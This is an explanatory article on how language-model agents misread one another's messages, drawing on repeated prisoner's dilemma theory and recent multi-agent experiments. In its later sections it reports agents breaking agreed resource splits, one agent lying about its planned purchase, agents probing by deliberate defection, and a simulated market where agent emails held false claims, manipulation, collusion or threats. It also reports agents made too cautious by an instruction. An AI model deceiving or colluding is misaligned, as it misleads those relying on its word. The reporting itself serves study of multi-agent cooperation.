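# Misread messages as a source of noise in cooperation between language-model agents

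## Repeated games, errors and messages

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model reads text, decides what to do and acts. Such agents often work in pairs or teams and coordinate largely by writing to one another. One agent can therefore misread another's friendly message as hostile and respond with hostility. Game theorists have studied a similar problem since the 1980s. In their models, two players repeatedly choose whether to help each other, and sometimes a move goes wrong or a player misperceives it. Game theorists call these errors noise. Their results come from algebra and from simple programs playing one another, so they aren't direct evidence about language models, but they show how much damage one mistake can do when both sides retaliate.

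### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeated

The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment, neither knowing what the other will do. To cooperate is to take the action that helps both sides, and to defect is to gain at the partner's expense. With the usual payoffs, a player earns:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3 (reward, R) | 0 (sucker's payoff, S) |
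| **Player defects** | 5 (temptation, T) | 1 (punishment, P) |

A player scores more by defecting whatever the partner does, getting 5 points instead of 3 if the partner cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. Two players who both reason this way get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Taking turns exploiting each other is also worse than cooperating, since 5 and 0 average only 2.5.

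In a repeated game, the same players face the same choice over many rounds, so each can respond to what the other did. Suppose that after every round there is a probability p of another, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* calls the "shadow of the future". Suppose also that the partner cooperates first and then copies the last move it saw. Always cooperating with this partner earns 3 points a round, for an expected total of 3/(1 − p). Always defecting earns 5 points once and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 5 + p/(1 − p), which is lower when p exceeds 1/2. Alternating between defection and cooperation earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, which is worse than always cooperating when p exceeds 2/3. So even a game expected to last just over three rounds can sustain cooperation.

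Repeating a game does not guarantee cooperation. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, since neither gains by changing alone. And if both know which round is the last, the argument for cooperating fails. Nobody can punish a defection in the final round, so both defect there. Cooperating in the round before cannot change that, so both defect in that round too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Experimenters usually hide the length of the game for this reason.

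### Tit for tat and the echo of one mistake

The copying partner is playing tit for tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then repeats the partner's last move as perceived. It became famous around 1980, when the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and ran two tournaments in which every program played every other. Tit for tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, won both the first, which had 14 entries, and the second, which had 63. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod’s second tournament*, got the surviving Fortran code to run again and replayed the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat came first in about 63 percent of the replays, so its victory was not a fluke, though a different program could have won by chance. The other entries also favored it. Entrants knew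 the result of the first tournament, many wrote programs that would cooperate well with tit for tat, and the programs cooperated 75 percent of the time on average.

None of those programs ever pressed the wrong button. Let two tit-for-tat players, A and B, cooperate until A defects by mistake in round 3:

| Round | A | B | Points (A, B) | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | cooperates | 3, 3 | both open with cooperation |
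| 2 | cooperates | cooperates | 3, 3 | each copies the other |
| 3 | **defects** | cooperates | 5, 0 | A's mistake |
| 4 | cooperates | defects | 0, 5 | A copies B's cooperation, B copies the mistake |
| 5 | defects | cooperates | 5, 0 | A copies B's retaliation |
| 6 | cooperates | defects | 0, 5 | and so on |

Unless there is another mistake, the players take turns defecting for the rest of the game, and each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. Another mistake is as likely to make matters worse as better. In round 7, for example, the rule has A defecting and B cooperating. If A cooperates by mistake, both players return to cooperating. If B defects by mistake, both keep defecting and get 1 point each per round until there is another mistake.

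A's move in each round copies B's move from the round before, which copied A's from the round before that, and so on back to the opening. The game therefore contains two independent chains of copies. Both begin with cooperation, and each copy has a small probability e of being reversed. After n rounds, the probability that a chain is at cooperation is 1/2 + 1/2 × (1 − 2e)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1 percent, that is 68 percent after 50 rounds, 57 percent after 100 and 51 percent after 200. A lower error rate slows the decline, but the probability still approaches 50 percent. In the long run, the four possible outcomes therefore occur equally often, and each player averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points per round.

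This is the drastic deterioration at arbitrarily low noise levels that Molander (1985) describes in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*. Given enough time, two tit-for-tat players who almost never err average the same score as two players tossing coins. The result depends on errors being symmetric, meaning that they are as likely to turn defection into cooperation as the reverse. If errors only turned cooperation into defection, both players would eventually defect in every round and score 1 point each time.

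Noise does less damage to tit for tat when it plays a mix of strategies than when it plays itself. When Knight and colleagues reversed 1 percent of moves in Axelrod's second tournament, average cooperation fell from 75 to 65 percent and tit for tat dropped out of the top ten. They add that this is a little unfair to the original entrants, who would have written more forgiving programs if the rules had included noise. In another tournament, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, chance altered 10 percent of moves and tit for tat still finished sixth of 21.

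### Wrong moves and wrong perceptions

A's mistake in the table was an implementation error, in which a player does something other than what it intended. In a perception error, a player misreads the partner's move or message. Suppose that in round 3 both players cooperate as intended, but B takes A's cooperation for a defection. In round 4 B defects while A cooperates, in round 5 A retaliates, and the echo continues as before. Tit for tat depends only on the partner's last perceived move, so both kinds of error lead to the same sequence of play.

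Implementation errors and misperceptions leave the players with very different beliefs. Yi, Baek and Choi (2016), in *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat*, state the usual assumption for implementation errors, which is that the history of moves is public. If A defects by mistake in round 3, both players' records show that defection. If A cooperates but B misperceives the move as a defection, their records differ. B's record shows A defecting in round 3, while A's shows both players cooperating until B defected in round 4 for no apparent reason. Each player then regards its own defections as fair responses to the other's.

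Much of the work on coping with noise covers cases where both players' records of the moves agree. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, define noise as random errors in implementing a choice. They compare generous tit for tat, contrite tit for tat (which accepts punishment for its own errors) and Pavlov, which switches its move whenever the last payoff was low. Generosity did very well against players that had not adapted to noise, but contrition restored cooperation even faster against players that had. However, contrition requires a player to know that it was at fault, and after a perception error neither player knows this.

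Other models deal with perception error. In one by Jonathan Bendor, players never see their partner's move. Each infers it from its own payoff, which is randomly raised or lowered, and infers wrongly when the change is large enough. This is closer to the position of an agent that has to infer what its partner did from a message.

### How much to forgive

Generous tit for tat always cooperates after perceived cooperation, and it forgives a perceived defection with a fixed probability g. Forgiveness shortens the cycle of retaliation that an error starts. It works for either kind of error because the forgiving player doesn't need to know who was at fault. But a player that forgives too often can be exploited, which limits how high g can be.

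In a long game with very rare errors, one way a player might try to exploit a generous partner is to defect once and then go back to cooperating. The defection gains T − R = 2 points. In the next round the partner retaliates with probability 1 − g, in which case the player loses R − S = 3 points, and after that both cooperate again. The defection brings no net gain on average as long as 3 × (1 − g) is at least 2, so g can be at most 1/3.

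The other temptation is to defect always. The partner then forgives in a share g of the rounds, giving the defector 5 points in those and 1 in the rest, or 1 + 4g on average. That stays at or below the 3 points of mutual cooperation as long as g is at most 1/2. The lower ceiling is the one that binds. In general form:

g = min{ 1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P) } = min{ 1/3, 1/2 } = 1/3

Two generous players recover faster the more they forgive, so they do best at the ceiling on forgiveness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the formula for this ceiling to Molander. It gives the value for these payoffs as 25 percent, which appears to be a mistake, since the formula it prints yields one third. *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma* (Grim 1996) also gives one third.

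After a mistaken defection, two generous players exchange an average of two retaliations before they return to cooperation. If chance reverses 1 percent of their moves, they cooperate about 97 percent of the time in the long run and average 2.97 points, compared with 50 percent and 2.25 points for plain tit for tat. If chance reverses 10 percent, the generous players cooperate about 79 percent of the time and average 2.74 points.

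The best rate of forgiveness depends on the payoffs and on who else is playing, so it is not always one third. Grim first reproduced an earlier simulation by Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund, in which strategies spread according to how well they scored against the whole population, and a strategy that forgave about a third of defections took over. When Grim put the players on a grid, where each met only its neighbours, the best strategy forgave two thirds. Generosity makes sense only while errors are fairly rare. As the error rate nears one half, a partner's moves become effectively random and carry almost no information about its strategy, so the best reply is to defect.

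### Players that read and write

Tit for tat depends only on whether the partner cooperated or defected in the previous round, whereas a language-model agent reads a text that grows as the game goes on. In the experiment reported in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026), the agents read the rules and the history of play and reasoned in writing before every move. They did not know that the games lasted 30 rounds, and 10 percent of their moves were reversed at random.

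One game between two agents who could not exchange messages shows how far this can depart from copying. They cooperated until round 6, when one defected on purpose to "probe the opponent's strategy". Retaliations followed, out of step, much as in the table above. A tit-for-tat pair would have continued this way until the next error, but by round 20 each of these agents had decided that the other was unlikely ever to cooperate again, and both defected to the end. The researchers picked this single game as an illustration, so it shows only that such a thing can happen. But a long record evidently lets an agent form a settled judgment of its partner's character, which tit for tat never does. A full transcript also preserves the discrepancy left by a perception error. Yi and colleagues point out that such a discrepancy soon drops out of memory when programs remember only the last few rounds.

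Some agents do not behave like reciprocators. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, had four small open-weight models play ten-round games with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. One of the games was Harmony, in which cooperating pays best whatever the partner does. Without messages, both agents switched their action every round in 591 of 600 pairs built on the model Qwen 2.5 7B. In nearly three quarters of those pairs, they switched together between cooperating and defecting, which two tit-for-tat players cannot do, whatever their first moves. Larger models may well be steadier, but it would be rash to assume that the algebra of tit for tat applies unchanged to a language model.

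Language-model agents can also send each other messages. In these experiments the messages are what economists call cheap talk, meaning that they are free to send and bind nobody. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a selfish player has no reason to believe them. Even a player who plans to defect gains from a partner's cooperation, so every player has reason to promise to cooperate and the promise carries no information. Repetition gives promises some value, because players can compare them with the moves that followed. *Cooperate to Compete* (2026) notes that over many rounds agents can revise their view of how reliable a partner's word is. Messages also change behaviour a good deal in practice. In experiments by Lorè and colleagues, agents that exchanged one sentence before each move switched actions in 19 percent of cases, compared with 64 percent without messages, averaged over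 all four models and all the games.

A move in the prisoner's dilemma is either to cooperate or to defect, so it can only be misread as the other move. A message can be misread in many more ways. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025), agents playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma in English wrote messages averaging 683 characters, long enough to include conditions, reassurances and complaints about the last round.

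In both the Tirapongprasert and the Lorè experiments, the agents also saw each other's past moves, so an agent that misjudged a message could check it against what its partner then did. Agents outside the laboratory often lack this check. Suppose one agent tells another that it has "held back" the shared test results. It may mean that it is waiting for the second agent's approval before publishing them, or that it is refusing to hand them over. If the second agent cannot see the files, the message is its only evidence of what the first has done and plans to do next.

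## What counts as misreading a message

For example, two language-model agents might share a pool of computing hours. In each round, each agent contributes 10 hours and then draws what its jobs need, usually about 10. Last round the pool ran out before one agent had finished, so it asked its partner for more hours. The partner now writes, "I'll hold back this round," meaning that it will draw only 6 hours. The first agent thinks the partner will contribute only 6, so it expects the partner to defect when the partner has actually offered to cooperate.

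Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, brings together research on misunderstanding from nine fields, including linguistics, psychology and communication engineering. Abbaschian defines a misunderstanding as a gap between the meaning a speaker wanted to convey, M, and the meaning the listener arrived at, M̂. Only gaps that matter count:

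d(M, M̂) ≥ τ

Here d is the distance between the two meanings, and τ is the distance at which the reader would act, commit or conclude differently. Abbaschian gives no number for either, so the formula provides a criterion but no measurement. If the writer means to draw 6 hours and the reader expects it to draw 7, the gap matters only if the reader would plan its jobs differently. Mistaking a smaller draw for a smaller payment matters much more, because the reader may cut its own payment in response.

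A misreading is a narrower kind of error, in which the words arrive intact but the reader gives them a meaning that the sender did not intend and the context did not support. The pool example meets all three conditions. The reader had just asked for more room, so the context supported reading the message as an offer to draw less, not as an announcement of a smaller payment. Without that request, either meaning would have been reasonable, and the agents would have had a misunderstanding but not a misreading. It makes no difference whether anyone notices the error. Abbaschian leaves detection out of the definition because otherwise a misunderstanding would stop being one as soon as somebody spotted it.

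### Kinds of misreading

In the pool example, the reader misreads the ambiguous phrase "hold back", which can mean to restrain oneself or to withhold something. "This round" is also ambiguous, since it could mean the round in progress or the one about to start. A reader can also understand a message's content but mistake its purpose, for instance by taking an unconditional offer to draw less as the opening of a bargain. Abbaschian's examples of this mistake include a request taken as a question and a warning taken as a threat.

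A reader can also understand every word as intended and still parse the sentence wrongly. Suppose the writer adds, "I'm not holding back because you overdrew." It is drawing less and wants to reassure its partner that this is not a reproach. The partner applies "not" to "holding back" instead of to the reason, and takes the sentence to mean "You overdrew, so I refuse to hold back."

Sometimes the reader adds content that no message contained. It might later write in its notes that its partner "cut its payment to punish me", though the partner never mentioned punishment. The 2025 survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* uses the term "communication hallucinations" for exchanges between agents that are inaccurate, misleading or fabricated. The term is broader than misreading, since it also covers falsehoods that the sender writes.

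Finally, two agents may use the same word differently. In an example from *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues, 2026), one agent tells another to "flag high-risk cases". The first counts any concern as high-risk and the second counts only severe ones, but both believe they are enforcing the same policy. This can happen even between copies of one model, because further training, different instructions or separate updates can shift how an agent uses a term. In the pool, one operator's instructions might use "hold back" to mean drawing less than one's allowance, while the other's use it to mean keeping hours out of the pool, without either agent noticing the ambiguity.

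Schoenegger and colleagues propose detecting such differences by showing both agents the same events and asking whether the term applies to each event. For "hold back", the events could be past rounds of the pool. A term passes if the agents contradict each other rarely enough, allowing for sample size. In their simulations, the limit was 5 percent disagreement at 95 percent confidence. By their formula, a term needs 52 comparisons to pass even if the agents never contradict each other. The procedure assumes that both agents answer honestly.

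### Noise in the channel and noise in the meaning

A message can also go wrong on its way to the reader. Weaver (1949), in *Recent Contributions to The Mathematical Theory of Communication*, distinguished three problems: how accurately symbols are transmitted, how precisely they convey the desired meaning, and how well that meaning produces the desired conduct. Claude Shannon's mathematical theory dealt with the first. Weaver called the noise in that theory, such as radio static or errors in a telegram, "engineering noise". He suggested adding "semantic noise", meaning distortions of meaning that the source does not intend but that affect the destination.

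Hockett (1952), in *An Approach to the Quantification of Semantic Noise*, described semantic noise as a discrepancy between the codes that the transmitter and the receiver use. This description fits two agents that define a word differently better than it fits a reader that invents content. Hockett used Spanish to distinguish failing to hear words from failing to understand them. A listener who replies *no entiendo* wants the words repeated, while one who replies *no comprendo* wants a paraphrase. An agent that misreads a message often has no reason to give either reply, because the wrong meaning makes sense to it.

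Channel faults can be just as hard to notice. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran teams of language-model agents more than 29,000 times on 100 tasks, including online shopping, software repair and office work, using three models and three ways of organising the team. In most runs, a program intercepted a message between agents and withheld it, delayed it, replaced it with an old one, removed part of it or altered its content. The program did not interfere with the agents' own reasoning, and the researchers compared the results with runs in which it changed nothing. In all, 15,882 faults reached their target, and 80 percent of those runs failed.

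For 8,335 of the failures, the logs were complete enough to show whether anything had raised an alarm. In 1,722 of them, or 20.7 percent, nothing had, and the run carried on and failed later. The share with no alarm was 76.2 percent when only part of the content arrived, 26.3 percent when the program had altered the content, and zero when the evidence for the final decision never arrived. A missing message tends to stop the work, but a shortened one can still look complete. In one forum task, a message lost three required pieces of evidence, and the agent checking it accepted it anyway. The team's final answer was correct, but the run counted as a failure because the supporting evidence was missing. The figures therefore depend partly on how strictly a task demands evidence.

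Overt failures fell much more than silent ones when the agent that made the final decision also received the evidence directly. The failure rate fell from about 95 percent to 32 percent in matched runs, but silent failures fell only from 17.6 percent of runs to 16.6 percent. Zhou and colleagues excluded errors in the agents' own reasoning, so these figures don't measure how often agents misread intact messages.

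A channel fault can also lead to a misunderstanding. Suppose the writer sends "I'll hold back this round so that you can finish your job" and only the first five words arrive. If the reader then expects a smaller payment, its mistake is more understandable because the writer's explanation is missing. An investigator can identify the fault by comparing the text the writer sent with the text that entered the reader's prompt. The same comparison helps classify lapses of memory. If software trims an old message from the prompt before the model runs, that is a channel fault, but if the message is still there and the model misreports it, the model has misread it.

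### Other errors that look like misreading

Several other things can go wrong in the pool although the reader understands the message perfectly:

| What happens | What the reader understands | Where the problem lies |
|---|---|---|
| The writer means to draw 6 hours, but a bug makes it draw 16 | the writer's real plan | implementation error |
| The writer promises to draw 6, plans to draw 16, and the reader believes it | what the writer wants it to believe | successful lie |
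| The writer makes the same false promise, and the reader doubts it | the promise, and that it is false | failed lie |
| The writer promises honestly to draw 6, and the reader doubts it | the promise, but not that it is honest | mistaken distrust |
| The writer promises honestly to draw 6, and the reader uses the chance to draw 14 | the promise, and that it is honest | deliberate defection |

Mistaken distrust is the hardest of these to tell from a misreading. The reader understands what its partner has promised but wrongly concludes that the partner won't do it. This is a failure of intention attribution, which is inferring what a partner intends to do from what it has said or done. It can lead to the same retaliation as a misreading, but a clearer message would not have prevented it.

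Distrusting a message is sometimes reasonable. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) describes a simulated market in which language-model agents traded by email for separate owners. The researchers' main classifier labelled 12.6 percent of the emails as containing false claims, manipulation, collusion or threats. An email's wording alone can't show that a claim is false, so the researchers also used the simulator's records and the agents' logged reasoning.

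A bad response is also weak evidence of misreading. *Prospective Interpretation Risk* (Yang, Deen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the question "Who designed this building?" A model that answers "an architect" has misread the question, while one that names the wrong architect has understood it and made a mistake. The study tested five open-weight models on 6,629 factual questions. Each model answered the question in one call and, in separate calls, chose which of two descriptions matched the task or rejected both.

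In about 56 percent of cases, the model identified the task correctly but gave a wrong answer. In 1.4 percent, it failed to identify the task but still answered correctly, and these cases made up nearly a third of all the failures to identify the task. Because the calls were separate, the method can't show what a model understood at the moment it answered. One model's errors also depended heavily on the order of the options, which may have little to do with how it understood the question.

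### What fixes the right reading

Whether a message has been misread depends on both what the sender intended and what the context supported. If only intention counted, an agent could write "I'll draw double" while meaning half, and every reader who believed it would be at fault. Intentions are also hard to observe, and Abbaschian requires outward evidence of them, such as a later correction or action, or the structure of the task. Yang and colleagues decline to treat a language model's written reasoning as ground truth. An experimenter could instead have the writer commit to a number of hours before it sends the message.

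Conventional meaning doesn't settle what "hold back" means either, and people rarely hold one another to literal wording anyway. In *Commitment and communication* (Bonalumi, Scott-Phillips and colleagues, 2020), people judged stories about broken promises. In one, Jack tells Ben that he needs his €200 back to pay the rent on Monday. Ben replies, "Don't worry, I will definitely pay you back," and pays on Thursday. Ben has kept his literal promise. But across three studies, whether people held a speaker to a promise depended mainly on whether the listener was relying on it and both of them knew this, and less on whether the speaker had spelled out the details. Courts can be more literal. When an attorney asked a Mr Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, he replied that his company had had one. His answer falsely implied that he had never had one himself, but he was cleared of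 perjury.

Contract law offers a closer model for the definition. Open Casebook's *Interpretation* reprints a rule from the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a standard summary of American law. When parties A and B attach different meanings to a term, A's meaning prevails if B had reason to know it and A had no reason to know B's. If neither had reason to know the other's meaning, neither is bound by it. A draft of a related rule, quoted in *Effect of Misunderstanding* (1966), applies only when the meanings are materially different, much like Abbaschian's threshold.

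Under these rules, convention still counts as evidence, but other evidence can outweigh it. In one illustration, a restaurant's lease requires the tenant to pay for "gas or fuel" used in cooking. In ordinary English, "fuel" would not include electricity, but if local restaurants use the word to include it, that usage may prevail. If the lease also requires a tenant who installs an electric range to add a meter and pay for the electricity it uses, however, the parties evidently did not adopt the local usage. Although contract law concerns what people owe each other rather than what an agent understood, its "reason to know" standard serves much the same purpose as context does in the definition of misreading.

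If a careful reader would have drawn the same wrong conclusion from a badly worded message, the error is a misunderstanding and not a misreading. Suppose the reader asks, "How much will you pay in?" The writer, still thinking about its draw, replies, "I'll hold back this round," meaning that it will draw less. The reader concludes that the payment will fall, as a careful reader would. Either kind of error may lead to retaliation, but only clearer writing would prevent this one. Yang and colleagues show how much wording can matter. They cut failures to identify the task by 44 percent by rewriting questions, mostly by adding a line that stated what kind of answer they wanted.

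A writer may also choose "hold back" because it is vague. The writer gets credit for restraint if the reader takes the friendly meaning, and it can still contribute less. Neither interpretation is then a misreading, because the writer didn't intend a single meaning. The same is true if the writer hasn't decided what it will do. But even when the vagueness is deliberate, the reader's meaning would prevail under the Restatement if the writer knew which meaning the reader would take and the reader knew of no other.

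A message can be misread even if the outcome is good. Suppose the reader misunderstands a message and expects its partner to contribute 4 fewer hours to the pool, so it draws 4 fewer itself to compensate. The pool ends the round with hours to spare, and nobody discovers the mistake. This still counts as a misreading because the wrong meaning changed what the reader did.

Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025), in *Successful Misunderstandings*, found a lasting version of this among simple learning programs, which were not language models. In each round, one program saw a red or green light and sent a signal. The other received the signal and opened or closed a switch. Each light had one correct action, which earned both programs a point, while the wrong one cost both a point. The sender never saw the action, the receiver never saw the light, and neither knew the rules for scoring. They took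 turns in the two roles and learned from the points alone. Suppose the correct actions are to open the switch on red and close it on green. Two programs, A and B, could then settle into these habits:

| | Signal for red | Signal for green | On receiving X | On receiving Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | X | Y | closes | opens |
| **B** | Y | X | opens | closes |

With the habits in the table, every round succeeds. When the light is red, either A sends X and B opens the switch, or B sends Y and A opens it. Yet A would close the switch if it received X. Kondylidis and colleagues counted a sender's intent as met if the sender, given its own signal, would have chosen the same action as the receiver. By that measure, the sender's intent is never met in the table's example. After 10,000 rounds, their pairs earned full reward, but the sender's intent was met only 49 percent of the time on average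 over 1,000 repetitions. It was met always or nearly always in about 40 percent of the repetitions, and almost never in another 40 percent.

The problem appeared when a third program joined. It received X from A when the light was red and from B when the light was green, so no single response to X could work. After another 10,000 rounds, the groups averaged 80 percent of the maximum reward, which means choosing the right action about nine times in ten. Groups whose founders shared meanings recovered fully, and the losses came from the others. Groups that began with three programs, all of which played with one another, acted as the sender intended 98 percent of the time and coped well when a fourth joined. But when two of the three never played together at first, the groups acted as intended only half the time, and reward fell to 71 percent of the maximum once those two could play together.

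Language models start with a large shared vocabulary, so the rates from this experiment don't apply to them. But the experiment shows that a long run of successful cooperation can't prove that two agents understand each other. Asking them may not settle it either, because, as Weaver pointed out, someone who answers "Certainly, I do" to "Do you now understand me?" may not have understood the question. Both agents in the pool could sincerely say that they know what "hold back" means, but asking each one "How many hours will you contribute?" would reveal that they mean different things.

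## How language-model agents come to misread one another

Two agents can keep using "hold back" in different senses as long as each assumes its own sense is the normal one. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues tested how readily language-model agents make this assumption in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026). Zero-shot coordination means working with an independently built partner without agreeing on anything beforehand. The researchers used nine small games in which both players always receive the same score, so neither can gain by deceiving the other.

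### Taking one's own convention for the natural one

In one of the games, Cat & Dog, a wall separates two players. Alice can see whether the animal on her side is a cat or a dog, but Bob can't. Alice can turn on a light on Bob's side, leave it off, remove the wall and lose 5 points, or end the game and gain 1 point. Bob then either guesses the animal, scoring 10 points if he is right and −10 if he is wrong, or takes half a point and stops. No rule links the light to either animal.

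Let q be the probability that Bob reads the light as Alice meant it. If Bob guesses, signalling with the light earns 10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10 points on average. Removing the wall lets Bob see the animal, which guarantees 10 − 5 = 5 points, so the light is the better choice only when q exceeds 3/4. Between strangers with no convention, q is about 1/2, so signalling earns about nothing on average. Bob should also be wary of guessing, which beats the half point on average only when q exceeds 0.525.

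The agents often signalled anyway. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, noted "no inherent reason to prefer one over the other". It then decided that an action such as switching on a light usually goes with the first option, the cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, reasoned that the "natural convention" was for the light to mean a dog, and never considered taking the half point.

Hayler and colleagues also asked five models to write programs that could play both roles, and then paired Alice from one program with Bob from another:

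| Model that wrote the program | One program in both roles | Two programs by the same model | Programs by different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.00 | 10.00 | −1.63 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.58 | 9.54 | −3.03 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.00 | 3.33 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −3.33 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.17 | −7.50 | 1.20 |
| **Average** | **9.75** | **2.41** | **−0.51** |

A program nearly always succeeds when paired with itself, because its Alice and its Bob share a convention. Programs by different models score about the same on average as blind guessing, well below the 5 points available for removing the wall. Programs by the same model don't always share a convention either. Those by Claude Opus 4.5 mostly clashed with one another, though each same-model figure is rough because it comes from only three pairings.

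Many of the programs based their conventions on the order of words. Some put "cat" before "dog" and "on" before "off", so they matched the lit bulb to the cat. Others treated off and on as 0 and 1, so they matched the dark bulb to the cat. The alphabetical order of the two animals' names also depends on the language, since in German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

Hayler and colleagues tested whether an agent that trusts its own sense of what is natural does well with a copy of itself. They told agents that choose each move as they go that their partner was an identical instance of the same model. GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall about 75 percent of the time to about 5 percent. Otherwise it turned on the light regardless of which animal it saw, so Bob learned nothing from the light. The model behaved as if it had a settled idea of the natural convention, though it had none.

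More capable models are not reliably better at this. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model than GPT-5.2, relied on the light in 89 to 95 percent of trials, depending on its reasoning effort. Claude Opus 5 relied on it in 100 percent of trials at low effort but 26 percent at high effort, and Grok 4.5 went from 75 to 51 percent. Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model, removed the wall more than 95 percent of the time when it saw a dog.

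Bob doesn't strictly misread the light, because a misreading requires context that supports the sender's meaning, and the context in Cat & Dog supports neither interpretation. The experiment is evidence about an earlier step, in which an agent sends or receives an ambiguous signal and treats its private interpretation as shared. The same thing happened in a small version of Hanabi, a card game in which players can't see their own cards and give each other hints about them. Most failures there came from mismatched assumptions. For example, a player who received a hint might assume that its partner wanted every hinted card played, when the partner hadn't meant that.

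Ordinary language gives a reader more clues to a message's meaning than a light bulb does, and agents can use it well. In a game called Hint-Guess, one player shows a card from its own hand to point out a card in its partner's. Four models always gave the hint a person would give when the right hint matched the target, resembled it, or ruled out the other cards, and they did so 94 percent of the time when the hint had to combine resemblance with ruling out. So the risk of misreading seems greatest when several conventions look equally reasonable and each agent notices only one.

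Agents can notice the problem if somebody points it out. Hayler and colleagues wrote a short instruction telling agents to avoid signals that could equally well mean the opposite. When both partners received it, every pairing in a small test with four models earned the safe 5 points. The instruction also made agents too cautious. In a ten-round version of the game, where partners can learn a convention from experience, pairs of GPT-5.2 agents averaged 83 points without the instruction and pairs of Grok 4.1 Fast agents averaged 96. With it, both fell to 50, because the agents gave up points to reveal the answer in every round and never developed a convention.

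### Losing track of what was agreed

People usually check, confirm and correct as they talk, to make sure they understand each other well enough for the purpose at hand. The psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan called this "grounding". The beliefs that both sides come to hold, and know that they both hold, are their common ground. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) examines how well language-model agents build common ground while bargaining, and whether they keep to it afterwards.

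In their game, two agents buy from a common pool that holds, for example, 10 units of wood, 10 of stone and 6 of gold. Each agent has a budget and three private projects. Each project needs a particular mix of resources and gives a different reward. The instructions tell each agent to maximise its own reward. Each agent sends up to five messages, and then both buy at the same time. If their combined purchases of any resource exceed the supply, neither gets anything.

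Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash played 720 four-round games in same-model and mixed pairs. The agents together bought too much in 15.7 percent of rounds. The share was 6.9 percent when both agents could have had their best outcome at once and 24.7 percent when their goals conflicted most. Weak arithmetic is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers used only scenarios that every model had solved alone when it had all the information.

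Many of these failures followed an apparent agreement. In one pattern, which Yao and colleagues call "proposer amnesia", an agent fails to honour a split that it suggested itself. One agent proposed to take 2 stone and 8 wood and leave its partner 8 stone and 2 wood, which would have earned each of them 9 points. The partner accepted and bought exactly that. When buying, the proposer recalled in its private reasoning roughly how much stone the partner would take, but not its own promise about the wood. It calculated that 10 wood would let it run its best project twice, and bought 10. Their purchases came to 12 units of wood from a pool of 10, so both agents got nothing. The proposer failed to use its earlier message even though the conversation was still in its prompt.

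In a second pattern, an agent remembers its commitment but abandons it. One agent offered to take 6 stone and 2 or 3 gold, its partner planned around the offer, and the first agent openly withdrew it in the last message before the purchase.

Yao and colleagues suggest that the models fail to connect the quantities they are about to buy with the quantities they promised earlier. That may be right, but rational defection would explain the wood example just as well, since keeping the promise was worth 9 points to the proposer and breaking it would have been worth 18 if the supply had allowed. The researchers leave distinguishing the two explanations to future work.

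Language models read the rounds and labeled them to estimate how common these problems were. The label for abandoning an agreement covers any round in which an agent publicly commits to something specific and then does something else without warning. Even a remark such as "I'm leaning toward focusing on stone" can count as a commitment. The label applied to 17.1 percent of all rounds and 41.7 percent of rounds in which the agents overdrew the pool. It explicitly excludes misunderstandings of what a commitment meant and includes deliberate breaches, so the 17.1 percent figure does not measure how often agents misread one another.

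Agents often leave their partners with something hard to interpret. When an agent breaks a commitment, its partner has to decide whether the agent forgot, changed its mind or lied. In one game, an agent announced a focus on silicon and then bought as much fiber as it could. The partner wrote in its private notes, "They lied to me!" In the same round, the partner told the agent that it was leaning toward fiber itself, and then bought 9 units of silicon.

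Another label, which comes closer to misreading, applies when the agents hold incompatible beliefs about the rules, the supply or each other's projects and don't resolve the difference within the round. The judges found this in 21.4 percent of all rounds and 38.8 percent of overdrawn ones. These figures and those for abandoned agreements are approximate. When people labelled 40 of the rounds, their agreement with the judges was 0.53 for incompatible beliefs and 0.63 for abandoned agreements, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

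Some of the incompatible beliefs came from project names. The game's software called each agent's projects "project_a", "project_b" and "project_c", although the two sets had nothing in common. In one game, an agent offered to clarify "my projects" and listed what each one needed. Its partner replied that the descriptions "don't match the rule sheet I have" and asked which set of rules the first agent was using. The partner had misread a statement about the first agent's projects as a claim about common rules, even though the message arrived intact and said "my", and the instructions had told both agents that the other had its own projects with different requirements. The duplicate names made this error easy to make, and a designer could avoid it by giving every project its own name.

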